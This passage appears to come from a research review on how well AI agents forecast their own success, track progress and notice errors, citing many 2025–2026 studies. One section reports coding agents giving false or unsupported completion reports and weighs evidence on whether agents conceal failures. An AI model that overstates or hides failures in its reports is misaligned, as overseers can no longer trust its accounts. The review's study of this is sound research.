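Kaddour and colleagues put the question to a separate agent, the assessor, instead of the agent doing the work. The assessor ran on the same model and could read and search the files but not edit them or run code. They used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks required changing an average of 107 lines across about four files.

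The assessor gave estimates before the task, at three points during it, and after it. For the last estimate, it saw the finished patch but not the steps that led to it. The table shows the average estimate, with AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the task | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
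| 25% of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After, standard review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Nearly every average estimate is far above the success rate. The exception is Claude's average three-quarters of the way through, which was too low at 17%. A calibrated assessor would have averaged 27% at every stage, but Claude's averages fell from 64% to 17%, then rose to 61%. The reviewer of the finished patch had different information and a different prompt, so the final rise does not show a single assessor revising its estimate.

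The estimates also score worse than a constant guess. Always reporting 27% for Claude would give a Brier score of about 0.20 (lower is better), while its best review method scored 0.26. The corresponding scores are 0.23 and 0.31 for GPT, and 0.17 and 0.51 for Gemini.

In all three models, AUROC was higher before the task than in the standard review afterwards, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how difficult the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the assessor gave it a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an option in Chromium, which the browser is built on. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

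The statistical evidence for this pattern is weak. For GPT, the 95% interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the task and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. None of the differences is significant. All three are in the same direction, but this adds little evidence because it would happen by chance a quarter of the time. Still, the results cast doubt on the assumption that a review of finished work must be more reliable than a forecast.

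The fall in confidence during the task was much clearer. From the first checkpoint to the last, confidence dropped in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's. But confidence in successful attempts stayed within about 5 percentage points of confidence in failing ones throughout, so the drop would not have helped an engineer decide which attempts to stop early. Claude's confidence dropped a little more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38). Gemini is a possible exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. With only 22 successes, that rise could be chance, and the size of Gemini's drops was not significantly related to the outcome.

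Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether the overconfidence came from models favouring their own work. On a sample of 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher, perhaps because those patches were better or looked better. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so self-preference can't be the main cause.

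### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

A standard reviewer judges whether a patch is correct. Kaddour and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the reviewer to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving its estimate. One patch, which failed, was supposed to make a new book identifier available in a library catalogue. The standard reviewer found that the added line matched the existing pattern and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer found that another function would still leave the identifier out of the response, and gave it 25%. The prompt had a smaller effect on the estimate for the failed login patch, which received 92% in a standard review and 85% from a bug-finding reviewer.

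On average, the new prompt lowered overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points and had the lowest calibration error of the review methods tested. It also cost more, at $0.52 per patch compared with $0.23.

A more suspicious reviewer could become better calibrated in two ways. It might find real faults, which would lower its estimates mainly for bad patches. Or it might lower every estimate by about the same amount, which helps calibration when the estimates are too high but doesn't help anyone pick out the bad patches. Let $d_S$ be the average drop on successful patches, $d_F$ the average drop on failed ones and $\bar y$ the success rate. Then

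$$\text{fall in overconfidence} = \bar y\, d_S + (1-\bar y)\, d_F,$$

$$\text{widening of the gap between successes and failures} = d_F - d_S.$$

| | Drop on successes | Drop on failures | Widening of the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

For GPT, the prompt only lowered the reviewer's estimates of success. Platt scaling of the standard reviews reduced expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. Such a low error is easy to achieve, since reporting 35% every time would also bring it close to zero, but the result does show that better calibration didn't depend on finding bugs. The prompt's advantage over Platt scaling is that it doesn't need a record of past outcomes.

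For Gemini and Claude, estimates dropped more on failed patches than on successful ones, as they would if the reviewer had found real faults. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. The difference between the drops was not statistically significant for either model, so it is plausible but not established that their estimates became better at distinguishing failed patches from successful ones.

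An overly critical reviewer may also reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, had five models judge whether short programs met their requirements. The models rejected more correct programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, reports that these increases ranged from 3.8 to 52 percentage points. Farrag repeated the study with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and found an increase of 5.4 points.

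Some of those rejections were right, because the benchmarks had labelled some defective programs correct. After Farrag corrected the labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also had to give an explanation and a fix. They accepted about 1% of the faulty programs with either prompt. So for newer models and short programs, the richer prompt reduces accuracy only slightly. However, it is a milder prompt than an instruction to hunt for bugs, and a patch of a hundred lines gives a reviewer many more chances to report a bug that isn't there.

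### Long research tasks

Deep-research agents, like coding agents, work for a long time, searching the web and reading pages until they can answer a difficult question. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models (two sizes of Qwen3.5, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6) on three sets of such questions. Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each call.

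Halfway through an attempt, stated confidence had an average AUROC of only 0.60. It was still below 0.70 when the attempt was 90% complete, then jumped to 0.85 at the last step. Measures based on token probabilities did worse, and classifiers that combined five measures did no better than stated confidence alone.

Suppose a program flags every attempt with confidence below 80%. If it checks halfway through, 68% of the flagged attempts go on to fail, hardly more than the 62% of all attempts that fail. If it checks at the end, 95% of the flagged attempts are failures, but it misses more than half of all failures. A live system would also have trouble finding the halfway point, since nobody knows an attempt's length until it ends.

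Li and colleagues then compared two ways of using confidence. In one, the agent paused to rethink whenever its confidence dropped during an attempt. In the other, it finished the attempt and, if its final confidence was below 90%, started again with the information that its first answer was probably wrong. Starting again gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three sets of questions.

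They attribute the weak early signal to agents often changing direction. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Over four searches, it changed its approach twice and its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. The search with the lowest confidence led to the answer, and confidence then rose to 95%. On the main English set of questions, 87% of attempts contained at least one change of direction, and the average was 8.5 changes.

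Confidence was much more informative after the last change of direction. For GLM-4.7, AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the last change to 0.74 five steps after it on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones, so difficulty can't explain the whole pattern. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing direction, because the later measurement is also closer to the end, when confidence becomes more informative anyway.

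The wording of the question may also matter. The main prompt asked how likely the next step was to produce useful information, which is not P(IS). Two other prompts asked for the chance that the current path would lead to the right answer, and one model showed the same trend with them on two sets of questions. Even these prompts leave out the chance of succeeding by another path. If an agent gives its current path a 20% chance, then switches to another and finds the answer, its AUROC falls even if the estimate was correct. These numbers don't predict failure early on, but it is unknown whether the same agents could predict it if asked directly about eventual success.

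Early confidence predicted success better in coding. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, three of the models had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through a task. Li and colleagues point out that commands change files, so an agent can't abandon an approach as freely as it can a web search. Only half the coding attempts contained a change of direction.

They also had a newer model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished research attempts and look for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the attempts, GLM-5.1's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end, GLM-4.7 did better, with 0.93 against 0.81. GLM-5.1's early advantage could come from being more capable, from judging another model's work rather than its own, or from answering a more specific question.

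### Why confidence rises in some studies and falls in others

Claude's confidence rose during the work in Barkan and colleagues' experiment and fell sharply in Kaddour and colleagues'. The most obvious difference is that Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work for the estimate, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. A copy that reads the same record has made no such commitment. This explanation would also fit the finding that models are overconfident in answers presented as their own.

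The assessor's position can't be the full explanation. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), agents assessed themselves during physical tasks. They first predicted almost complete success, then lowered their forecasts as they worked. The choice of model also matters, since GPT-4o's confidence came closer to its success rate in the same set-up that made the Sonnet models more overconfident. The starting level has an effect too, because an assessor that begins at 99%, as Gemini did, can hardly become more confident.

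The prompts also differed. Barkan and colleagues' agents were told only to give accurate estimates, while the assessor in the other study had to consider whether the approach was sound and whether the agent showed signs of confusion. An assessor asked to look for such problems can easily find them in a half-finished patch. The tasks were also harder, and the Claude models were different. No study here varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would ask the working agent and a copy of it the same question at the same points in the same attempts.

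More importantly, both studies found that confidence was usually too high and usually drifted in a way that a calibrated forecaster's would not. Seeing more of the work did not reliably help models distinguish attempts that would fail from those that would succeed in either study.

### Newer models

These results come from models that are no longer the latest. The newest models in Barkan and colleagues' study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Kaddour and colleagues' three models also date from late 2025. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon among the most recent leading models as of October 2026.

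Repeating the older experiments would not always be informative. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) lists a score of 92.2% for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified. At that success rate, a model that reported 100% confidence on every task would be overconfident by only about 8 percentage points.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026). Nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, worked through chains of 5 to 15 large programming requests. Each request built on the agent's own earlier code. The researchers recorded whether each of 2,157 of the agents' final reports called the work complete without mentioning any shortcoming. They did not ask the agents for probabilities.

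Steps with such a clean report still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Agents gave clean reports on 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed. If a clean report counts as high confidence and anything else as low, the AUROC is about 0.6, similar to the better figures from Kaddour and colleagues' assessors.

The average covers large differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 26% of the time after a clean report, compared with 43% overall, so its reports helped predict success. Grok 4.7 failed 82% of the time after a clean report and 86% overall. Some of these failures may be hard for any agent to detect from the current request alone, because faults in earlier code carry forward. Only 14% of the steps that followed a failed step passed.

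Zeng and colleagues also found a likely reason why agents are so confident in finished work. Agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, and an agent that has misread the specification will write tests with the same mistake. In one attempt to build a web page layout engine, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the sizes of floating elements wrong. Two public tests covered floating elements, compared with 22 hidden ones. In successful attempts, agents more often checked their work against something independent, such as an official test suite or the behaviour of the original program.

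## Tracking progress and noticing errors during a task

During a task, an agent judges what it has achieved so far, whether its last action helped, and whether something has gone wrong. An evaluator can check these judgments immediately, but must wait until the task ends to check the agent's forecast of success.

*EmbodiedMonitor* gives the example of a household robot that has to put a key on a table. The robot must hold the key before placing it, so picking it up is progress and dropping it on the way is a setback. Looking into an empty drawer changes nothing. Once the key is on the table, letting go of it no longer counts as a setback. A simulator stores the position of every object at every step, so a program can determine the right label for each step and compare it with the robot's own report.

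Opening the empty drawer brought no progress, but it wasn't necessarily an error, since the drawer may have been a sensible place to look. If something knocked the key out of the robot's hand, the drop wasn't the robot's mistake either. The robot makes a monitoring error if it still believes it holds the key, and the simulator's record shows that too. For a coding agent, the files, test results and command log serve the same purpose, although they can't reveal a fault that no test covers.

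### EmbodiedMonitor

*EmbodiedMonitor* tested eight models on 100 tasks in simulated homes. Some tasks only required waving a hand, while others had several parts, such as eating bread and then lying down. In each round, the agent received an image from its own viewpoint, a text description of itself and the objects in view, and a history of its actions and reports. It then listed the requirements it had already met, reported whether the last step had brought progress, no change or a setback, and predicted which requirements it would have met by the end. It also gave its confidence in each report. A list counted as correct only if it had no omissions or additions.

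The simulator sometimes disrupted the agent's work without giving an error message. It could make the agent drop an object, stop it on the way to a target, or turn the lights back on after the agent switched them off. The next image and description usually showed what had happened. About half of the 800 runs had no disruptions, and the average was 0.92 per run.

Late in a run, the models overestimated their progress by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Their earlier overestimates were smaller, perhaps because an agent that has just started is usually right to report that it has achieved nothing. Later, it has to check whether each new action worked and whether its earlier results still hold. Seven of the models became less confident late in the run, but their accuracy fell further. Gemini's average confidence stayed between 96.2% and 96.9% throughout.

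The models recognised real progress fairly well. Their errors were mostly reporting progress when nothing had changed and missing setbacks. Acting on the wrong object accounted for 71% of GPT-6 Luna's false progress reports and 67% of DeepSeek's. One agent, which had to wash its face and then eat bread, picked up an eggplant, ate it and inferred that it had eaten the bread. It reported progress at both steps, with 99% and 96% confidence. GPT-6.1 Terra more often had the right object but had not met the task's conditions. Models also counted preparations, such as opening a cabinet, as progress, or counted the same achievement twice. These shares are approximate because GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the eight models tested, categorised the false reports.

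Confidence still helped separate correct reports from incorrect ones. With all runs pooled, AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.93 across models and kinds of report. The table shows the two judgments about the present, with the average AUROC within single runs in brackets.

| Model | What has been achieved | Whether the last step helped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.93 (0.95) | 0.83 (0.82) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.89 (0.80) | 0.75 (0.69) |
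| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.89 (0.85) | 0.76 (0.75) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.87 (0.81) | 0.61 (0.54) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.86 (0.82) | 0.64 (0.59) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.85 (0.86) | 0.66 (0.63) |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.71 (0.70) | 0.61 (0.57) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.63 (0.56) | 0.53 (0.50) |

For every model, confidence predicted errors in the list of achievements better than errors about the last step. Timing may explain part of the higher figures for achievements, because confidence and accuracy both fell late in the run for most models. Depth-matched AUROC, which compares only reports from the same stage of a run, would remove this effect.

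The researchers also rescaled each model's confidence with a curve similar to Platt scaling, which lowered calibration error for every model. For Gemini's judgments of the last step, the error fell from 20.4% to 0.03%. But all the rescaled reports fell into a single bin, so the low error, like System A's, is not evidence that Gemini could identify its mistakes.

### The dropped bread

One agent had to find some bread, eat it and then lie down. The simulator made it drop the bread, so it should have reported a setback for that step. Instead, it reported progress with 88% confidence, reasoning that its empty hand suggested it had finished eating.

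The agent's hand would have been empty whether it had eaten the bread or dropped it, so its empty hand couldn't show which had happened. The agent could have detected its error from its unchanged hunger level and the bread clearly visible on the floor, but it cited neither in its stated reason.

An agent that believes it has eaten the bread only has to lie down, so it should expect to succeed. *EmbodiedMonitor* doesn't give the forecasts from this run, but the pattern appears in the data as a whole. Agents mostly kept the same forecast from one round to the next, usually that they would meet every requirement. In those cases, all eight models became more confident on average after reporting progress, even when the report was false. Their confidence rose less after false reports than after true ones, which suggests they were somewhat sensitive to the difference between the two.

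The effect was larger when an agent changed its forecast in the same round as a false progress report. On average, its estimate of how much it would eventually complete rose by 30.6 percentage points, while forecast accuracy fell by 27.3 points. Revised forecasts were usually more accurate, with accuracy rising by 36 to 59 points across all revisions, depending on the model.

These figures don't prove that the false step report caused the higher forecast. The agent produces both in the same round, so a single misreading of the scene could have caused both. A researcher could test this by correcting the step report in the agent's history and asking for the forecast again.

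### SCOPER and Agent-BRACE

A second benchmark measures how much an agent would gain from knowing whether its last action worked. In *SCOPER*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on 870 simulated household tasks. A rule-based program carried out the chosen actions, so clumsy movement couldn't explain the failures. The agents had to judge the results from images alone, because the accompanying text described an action as finished even when the program had rejected it. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 42.1% of tasks, compared with 95.4% for people using the same interface.

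Wei and colleagues then gave the agents one piece of true information at a time. Telling them after each action whether it had its intended effect raised success by 6.8 to 12.4 percentage points, while telling them the true state of every visible object raised it by only 2.1 to 3.6. This shows that better judgments of the last action would help these agents a lot. It doesn't show that the models see well and judge badly, because, as the researchers acknowledge, a verdict on the last action is more directly useful than a list of object states.

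The agents also misjudged when they had finished. Between 30% and 55% of failed attempts ended because the agent stopped too early. Agents also sometimes reached the goal and kept going. An attempt counted only if the agent stopped with the goal still met, so some of these agents must have undone their work or run out of actions. Stopping every attempt when it first reached the goal would have raised success by 9 to 12 points.

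Wei and colleagues built an agent that compares images from before and after each action and keeps a requirement open until it has evidence that the requirement is met. The same model chooses the actions and checks the results. Combining this memory and checking with a simple program that limited searches and retries raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate by 18.8 points. Memory and checks alone added 5.4 points, and more than half of all attempts ran out of actions because the agent kept exploring and confirming. The program alone added 3.9 points. The larger gain from combining them is a good example of monitoring that needs suitable control to be fully effective. GPT-6 Astra gained less, at 4.8 points.

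Unlike SCOPER, *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) has a model state its confidence, but about the agent's surroundings instead of its performance. The system plays text adventure games using two small models. One keeps a list of claims, such as where an object is, each with one of seven labels from "confirmed" to "unknown". The other chooses actions using that list, the goal and the latest observation. Averaged over three kinds of game, the version built on Qwen3-4B succeeded 79.3% of the time. With only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown", it succeeded 65.3% of the time, so the finer-grained labels seem to help the agent choose actions.

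The evidence on calibration is weaker. The average Brier score of the claims improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14. The paper describes this as below the chance level of 0.25, but 0.28 is higher, and therefore worse, than the 0.25 a model would get by giving every claim a 50% probability. Part of the problem is that the scoring treats "unknown" as a probability of zero. If half the claims with that label are true, their average penalty is 0.5, twice what it would be if "unknown" meant 50%. The score can therefore improve just because the model uses the label less. Another language model decided which claims were true, and a model of the same type had supplied rewards during training.

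### Noticing errors in text and code

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it did not notice it, because it noticed that something was wrong but could not find where, or because it found the error but did not know the right answer. A study by Li, summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), measures these abilities separately. It found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did, perhaps because the errors that strong models still make are harder to correct. A low correction rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is bad at noticing mistakes.

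Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, kept the error the same and changed only whose it appeared to be. In one version, the model's own reply contains the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model can continue from there. In the other, the same claim is in the user's message. Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

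A model's self-correction blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate is lower for its own errors than for a user's. For example, a model that recovers from a user's errors 80% of the time and from its own 28% of the time has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so in many cases the models could correct the error but didn't start to do so on their own.

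However, Tsui had inserted these errors, and the models would be unlikely to make many of them. When mistakes that models had actually made and left uncorrected were moved to the user's message, the models corrected only 4% to 11% of them. The models may lack the knowledge to recognize the rest, whoever seems to have made them.

Similar results come from code that models wrote themselves. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches and rate their correctness. When the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch one turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply, mainly because models rated failing patches higher. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect.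 The drop is more informative than the absolute values, because 0.99 is far above what Kaddour and colleagues found for reviews of finished patches on a harder benchmark.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found no clear benefit from reviewing work in a fresh conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, was 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that chance could easily explain. The test is limited because the errors were again not the model's own, the fresh reviewer didn't see the original request, and Song couldn't verify that the records of these reviews were unedited.

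Adding a review by a different model helped more. One fresh review by Claude and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from a better reviewer rather than a second point of view. The results may also depend on how much the writer has already checked. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) reports opposite outcomes when Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed their own drafts, and suggests that Claude had already caught most of what a reviewer could find.

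Current coding agents also seem to be much better at fixing a known fault than at recognising one. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 software changes that had each introduced a fault that developers later found and repaired. One change altered how the testing tool Pytest recognises isolated Python installations, and 23 days later developers found that it failed for users of the package manager conda. Eleven models completed the original task in 60.7% of attempts on average, but did so without introducing the later fault in only 14.8%. When the researchers described the fault to the models, the success rate was 91.2%.

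This is a demanding comparison for the models, because the original developer and whoever reviewed the change also missed every one of these faults. Half of the faults took 88 days or more to repair. Still, fewer than a quarter of the successful patches avoided a fault that the same models could usually fix once they knew about it. A prompt to think ahead raised Claude Opus 5's rate of avoiding faults by 11 points, although such prompts often made models worse at the original task.

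### Failing to notice and failing to report

An agent may falsely report success because it missed a problem or because it noticed the problem and left it out. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the logs of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. They also studied 339 such claims that agents had admitted making after a user objected, and 69% of those overstated what the work had achieved.

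When an agent admits an error after a user objects, the admission doesn't show that the agent knew earlier, because the objection is new evidence. One agent claimed that its fix would ensure the database tables existed. It re-examined its code only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. It then found that the code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. Another agent filtered a code checker's output down to one line, which showed that the checker had examined 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean," but a later check found a formatting error. Because it had filtered the output, the agent may never have seen a warning.

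In Wang and colleagues' study of agents that build other agents, all nine unsupported reports falsely claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the logs. Some agents vouched for code that they had never run in its final form. Either unfounded optimism or deliberate concealment would produce this pattern.

To separate the two explanations, researchers first need to establish what the agent saw. *Truthgate* (2026) describes a pilot in which Qwen3.5-4B had to repair small programs, some with tests that could not all pass. The researchers logged whether the agent saw tests fail or edited them, and then whether its report of "done" mentioned this. The agent hid nothing in 36 impossible runs, which puts the likely rate of hiding below about 8% in this setting. When the prompt no longer told it to disclose such failures, it declared the work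 done in 4 of 12 runs but still disclosed the problem each time. The pilot tested only one small model on simple tasks, so it offers little basis for generalising, but its method separates the two explanations better than counting false reports does.

Without such a log, it is easy to mistake an error for a lie. *DecepEval* (2026) describes an agent that reported that all tests passed and the task was complete, although it had not changed the faulty file. A judging model labelled this deception rather than ordinary error, partly because hidden tests failed. But the agent couldn't have seen those tests, and the visible ones didn't trigger the fault. The unchanged file is better evidence of deception, because the agent should have known from its own actions that it had repaired nothing, but it could still have overlooked this.

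Some researchers look inside the model for knowledge it does not report. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect wrong solutions to mathematics problems from a model's activations. With Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence, which averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors and conceal them.

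That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer 74% of the time on questions a model had answered wrongly. Yuan and colleagues also argue that the signal was hidden, citing a classifier that read the text of the first reasoning step and reached only 0.59, against 0.79 for the probe. But their classifier relied on word frequencies, so it couldn't check the mathematics as a competent reader would.

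The case for concealment would be stronger with several kinds of evidence together. First, the log would need to contain signs of failure that reached the agent before it wrote its report. If a fresh copy of the agent recognised the failure from the same log, lack of ability would be a less likely explanation. The agent might also act on the problem, for instance by avoiding the broken function in later steps, while still reporting that everything worked. If its reports became more candid when there was no penalty for admitting failure, that would also suggest withholding. In the dropped-bread run, the agent gave a mistaken reason for its mistaken report. This fits a failure to notice better than it fits concealment, although the reason is only another report.

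Yuan and colleagues altered the error signal in a model's activations in several ways, but they measured whether the model's answers improved, and found little or no gain. To learn whether the signal influences what a model reports, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the model's stated confidence changes. Others have done this with the activations related to certainty in Llama-3.1-8B.

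## Judging what has been learned and where it came from

A coding agent that has just read the manual for an unfamiliar library must decide whether to start work or reread the difficult chapters. Students face a similar choice before an exam. Psychologists have a standard experiment to test how well people judge what they have learned.

### Predicting one's own recall

A participant studies a list of word pairs, such as mother–child, the example in *When Memory and Metamemory Align*. For each pair, they estimate their chance of recalling the second word when later shown the first. This estimate is a judgment of learning. The researchers then test the participant's recall and compare each prediction with the result.

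Suppose someone predicts 90%, 70%, 60% and 20% for four pairs, and goes on to recall the first and third. Their average prediction was 60% and they recalled 50%, so they were overconfident by 10 percentage points. To measure discrimination, psychologists usually compare every recalled item with every forgotten one and calculate the Goodman–Kruskal gamma:

$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ counts the comparisons in which the recalled item had the higher prediction and $D$ those in which it had the lower one. Here $C$ is 3 and $D$ is 1, so gamma is 0.5. Gamma leaves out ties. When there are none, it equals twice the AUROC minus 1, so this learner's AUROC is 0.75.

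In *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, Koriat (1997) argued that people infer these predictions from cues rather than sensing how strong each memory is. Intrinsic cues are features of the material, such as whether the two words are related. Extrinsic cues concern the conditions of study, such as how often the person saw the pair. Mnemonic cues come from the person's own experience with the item, such as how easily the second word comes to mind. On this account, a prediction is accurate only to the extent that its cues are related to performance on the later test.

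Koriat's experiments showed that people give some cues too little weight when predicting what they will recall. The difficulty of a pair affected predictions about as much as recall, but repeating a pair or showing it for longer affected predictions less, so people underestimated how much extra study would help. With practice on the same list, they became more underconfident but also better at telling which items they would recall.

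Koriat also describes an experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan in which the cues misled participants. They studied related pairs until they had recalled them twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them eight times. They predicted that they would remember the related pairs better, but they later remembered the unrelated pairs better.

These judgments may be accurate largely because anyone can see that some items are harder than others. One person's predictions match another person's recall moderately well. Similarly, in Moran and Whiting's study, the average judgment of 20 language models predicted each model's success. In another experiment that Koriat cites, estimates people made before studying the material correlated at about 0.50 with their later recall. A prediction made after studying can therefore look fairly accurate without reflecting anything about the learning.

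People predict their recall much better if they wait before judging it. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Rhodes and Tauber found an average gamma of 0.42 for judgments made immediately after studying an item and 0.77 for delayed judgments. *A Bayesian Inference Model for Metamemory* recounts an explanation by Spellman and Bjork: after a delay, people try to retrieve the item and judge by whether they succeed. Immediately after study, the item is still in short-term memory, so the attempt would succeed for almost anything.

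A language model with the manual still in its context is in much the same position as someone judging their learning right after studying. It can answer practice questions by looking back at the text, so its answers are weak evidence of how it will do once the text is gone.

### An early attempt with language models

Huff and Ulakci (2024), in *Judgment of Learning*, compared people with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. They used garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to a wrong interpretation at first, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." Each one followed a sentence that either fitted it ("Bill has chronic alcoholism") or did not ("Bill likes to play golf").

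Seventy-eight people each read 22 of these combinations and rated how memorable the garden-path sentence was, from 1 to 10. They then saw 44 garden-path sentences and had to say which ones they had read. The models rated combinations of the same kind, 100 times each.

People's ratings predicted which sentences they would recognise, but no model's ratings did so reliably. After a fitting sentence, the slope relating ratings to recognition was 0.167 for people (95% interval 0.018 to 0.316) and 0.045 for GPT-4o (−0.159 to 0.248). GPT-4o's interval includes the human value, so this is only weak evidence that its ratings predicted recognition less well than people's.

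The comparison also favoured the people, who were predicting their own memory and could take into account how carefully they had just read a sentence. The models were predicting the memory of strangers. A fairer baseline would be one person's predictions of what another person would remember.

Above all, the models neither studied for a later test nor took one. Huff and Ulakci measured whether models can predict human memory, which doesn't directly test whether a model can monitor its own learning.

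### What a direct test would need

A direct experiment would have a model study new material, predict its own result on each item and then take a test. Invented facts would work well because the model could not already know them from training. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), models studied facts that linked people to places, then had to tell these facts from false ones made by rearranging the same people and places. A researcher could turn this into a judgment-of-learning experiment by asking the model, between study and test, for a prediction about each fact.

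The test would also have to be hard enough that the model gets some items wrong. A capable model might get every item right if the list is short and still in its context, and then the test couldn't show whether the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A long list or a lot of intervening work would make the test harder. The researcher could also remove the original text and leave the model only its own notes, so that it would have to judge whether the notes were good enough. Another option is to train the facts into the weights, but tracking competence across weight updates has its own problems.

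The hardest part would be separating what the model has learned from how difficult the material looks. The researcher could choose some facts at random to appear once and others to appear four times. If repetition improved the model's recall but not its predictions, the model would be making the same mistake as Koriat's participants. If the predictions also improved, the model might simply have counted the repetitions, as any reader could. To rule this out, the researcher would need the test of privileged access, in which a second model reads the same material and predicts the first model's results.

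Researchers have done more work on a related ability, which is learning about one's own competence from a record of successes and failures.

### Nine work contracts

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues cast the model as a software contractor that receives nine offers in a row. Each offer is for a short Python task that pays $1 for correct code and costs $1 for incorrect code. The model states its chance of success and accepts or declines. Its earlier offers, decisions, code and results stay in the context, so it can learn from them.

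To build the offers, the researchers picked out 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. A sequence of nine offers can combine solvable and unsolvable tasks in $2^9 = 512$ ways, and they used each combination once. Half the offers at every position were therefore solvable, whatever had come before. (For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they replaced the tasks that did not fit.)

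If a model accepts a share $a_S$ of the solvable offers and $a_F$ of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per offer in dollars is

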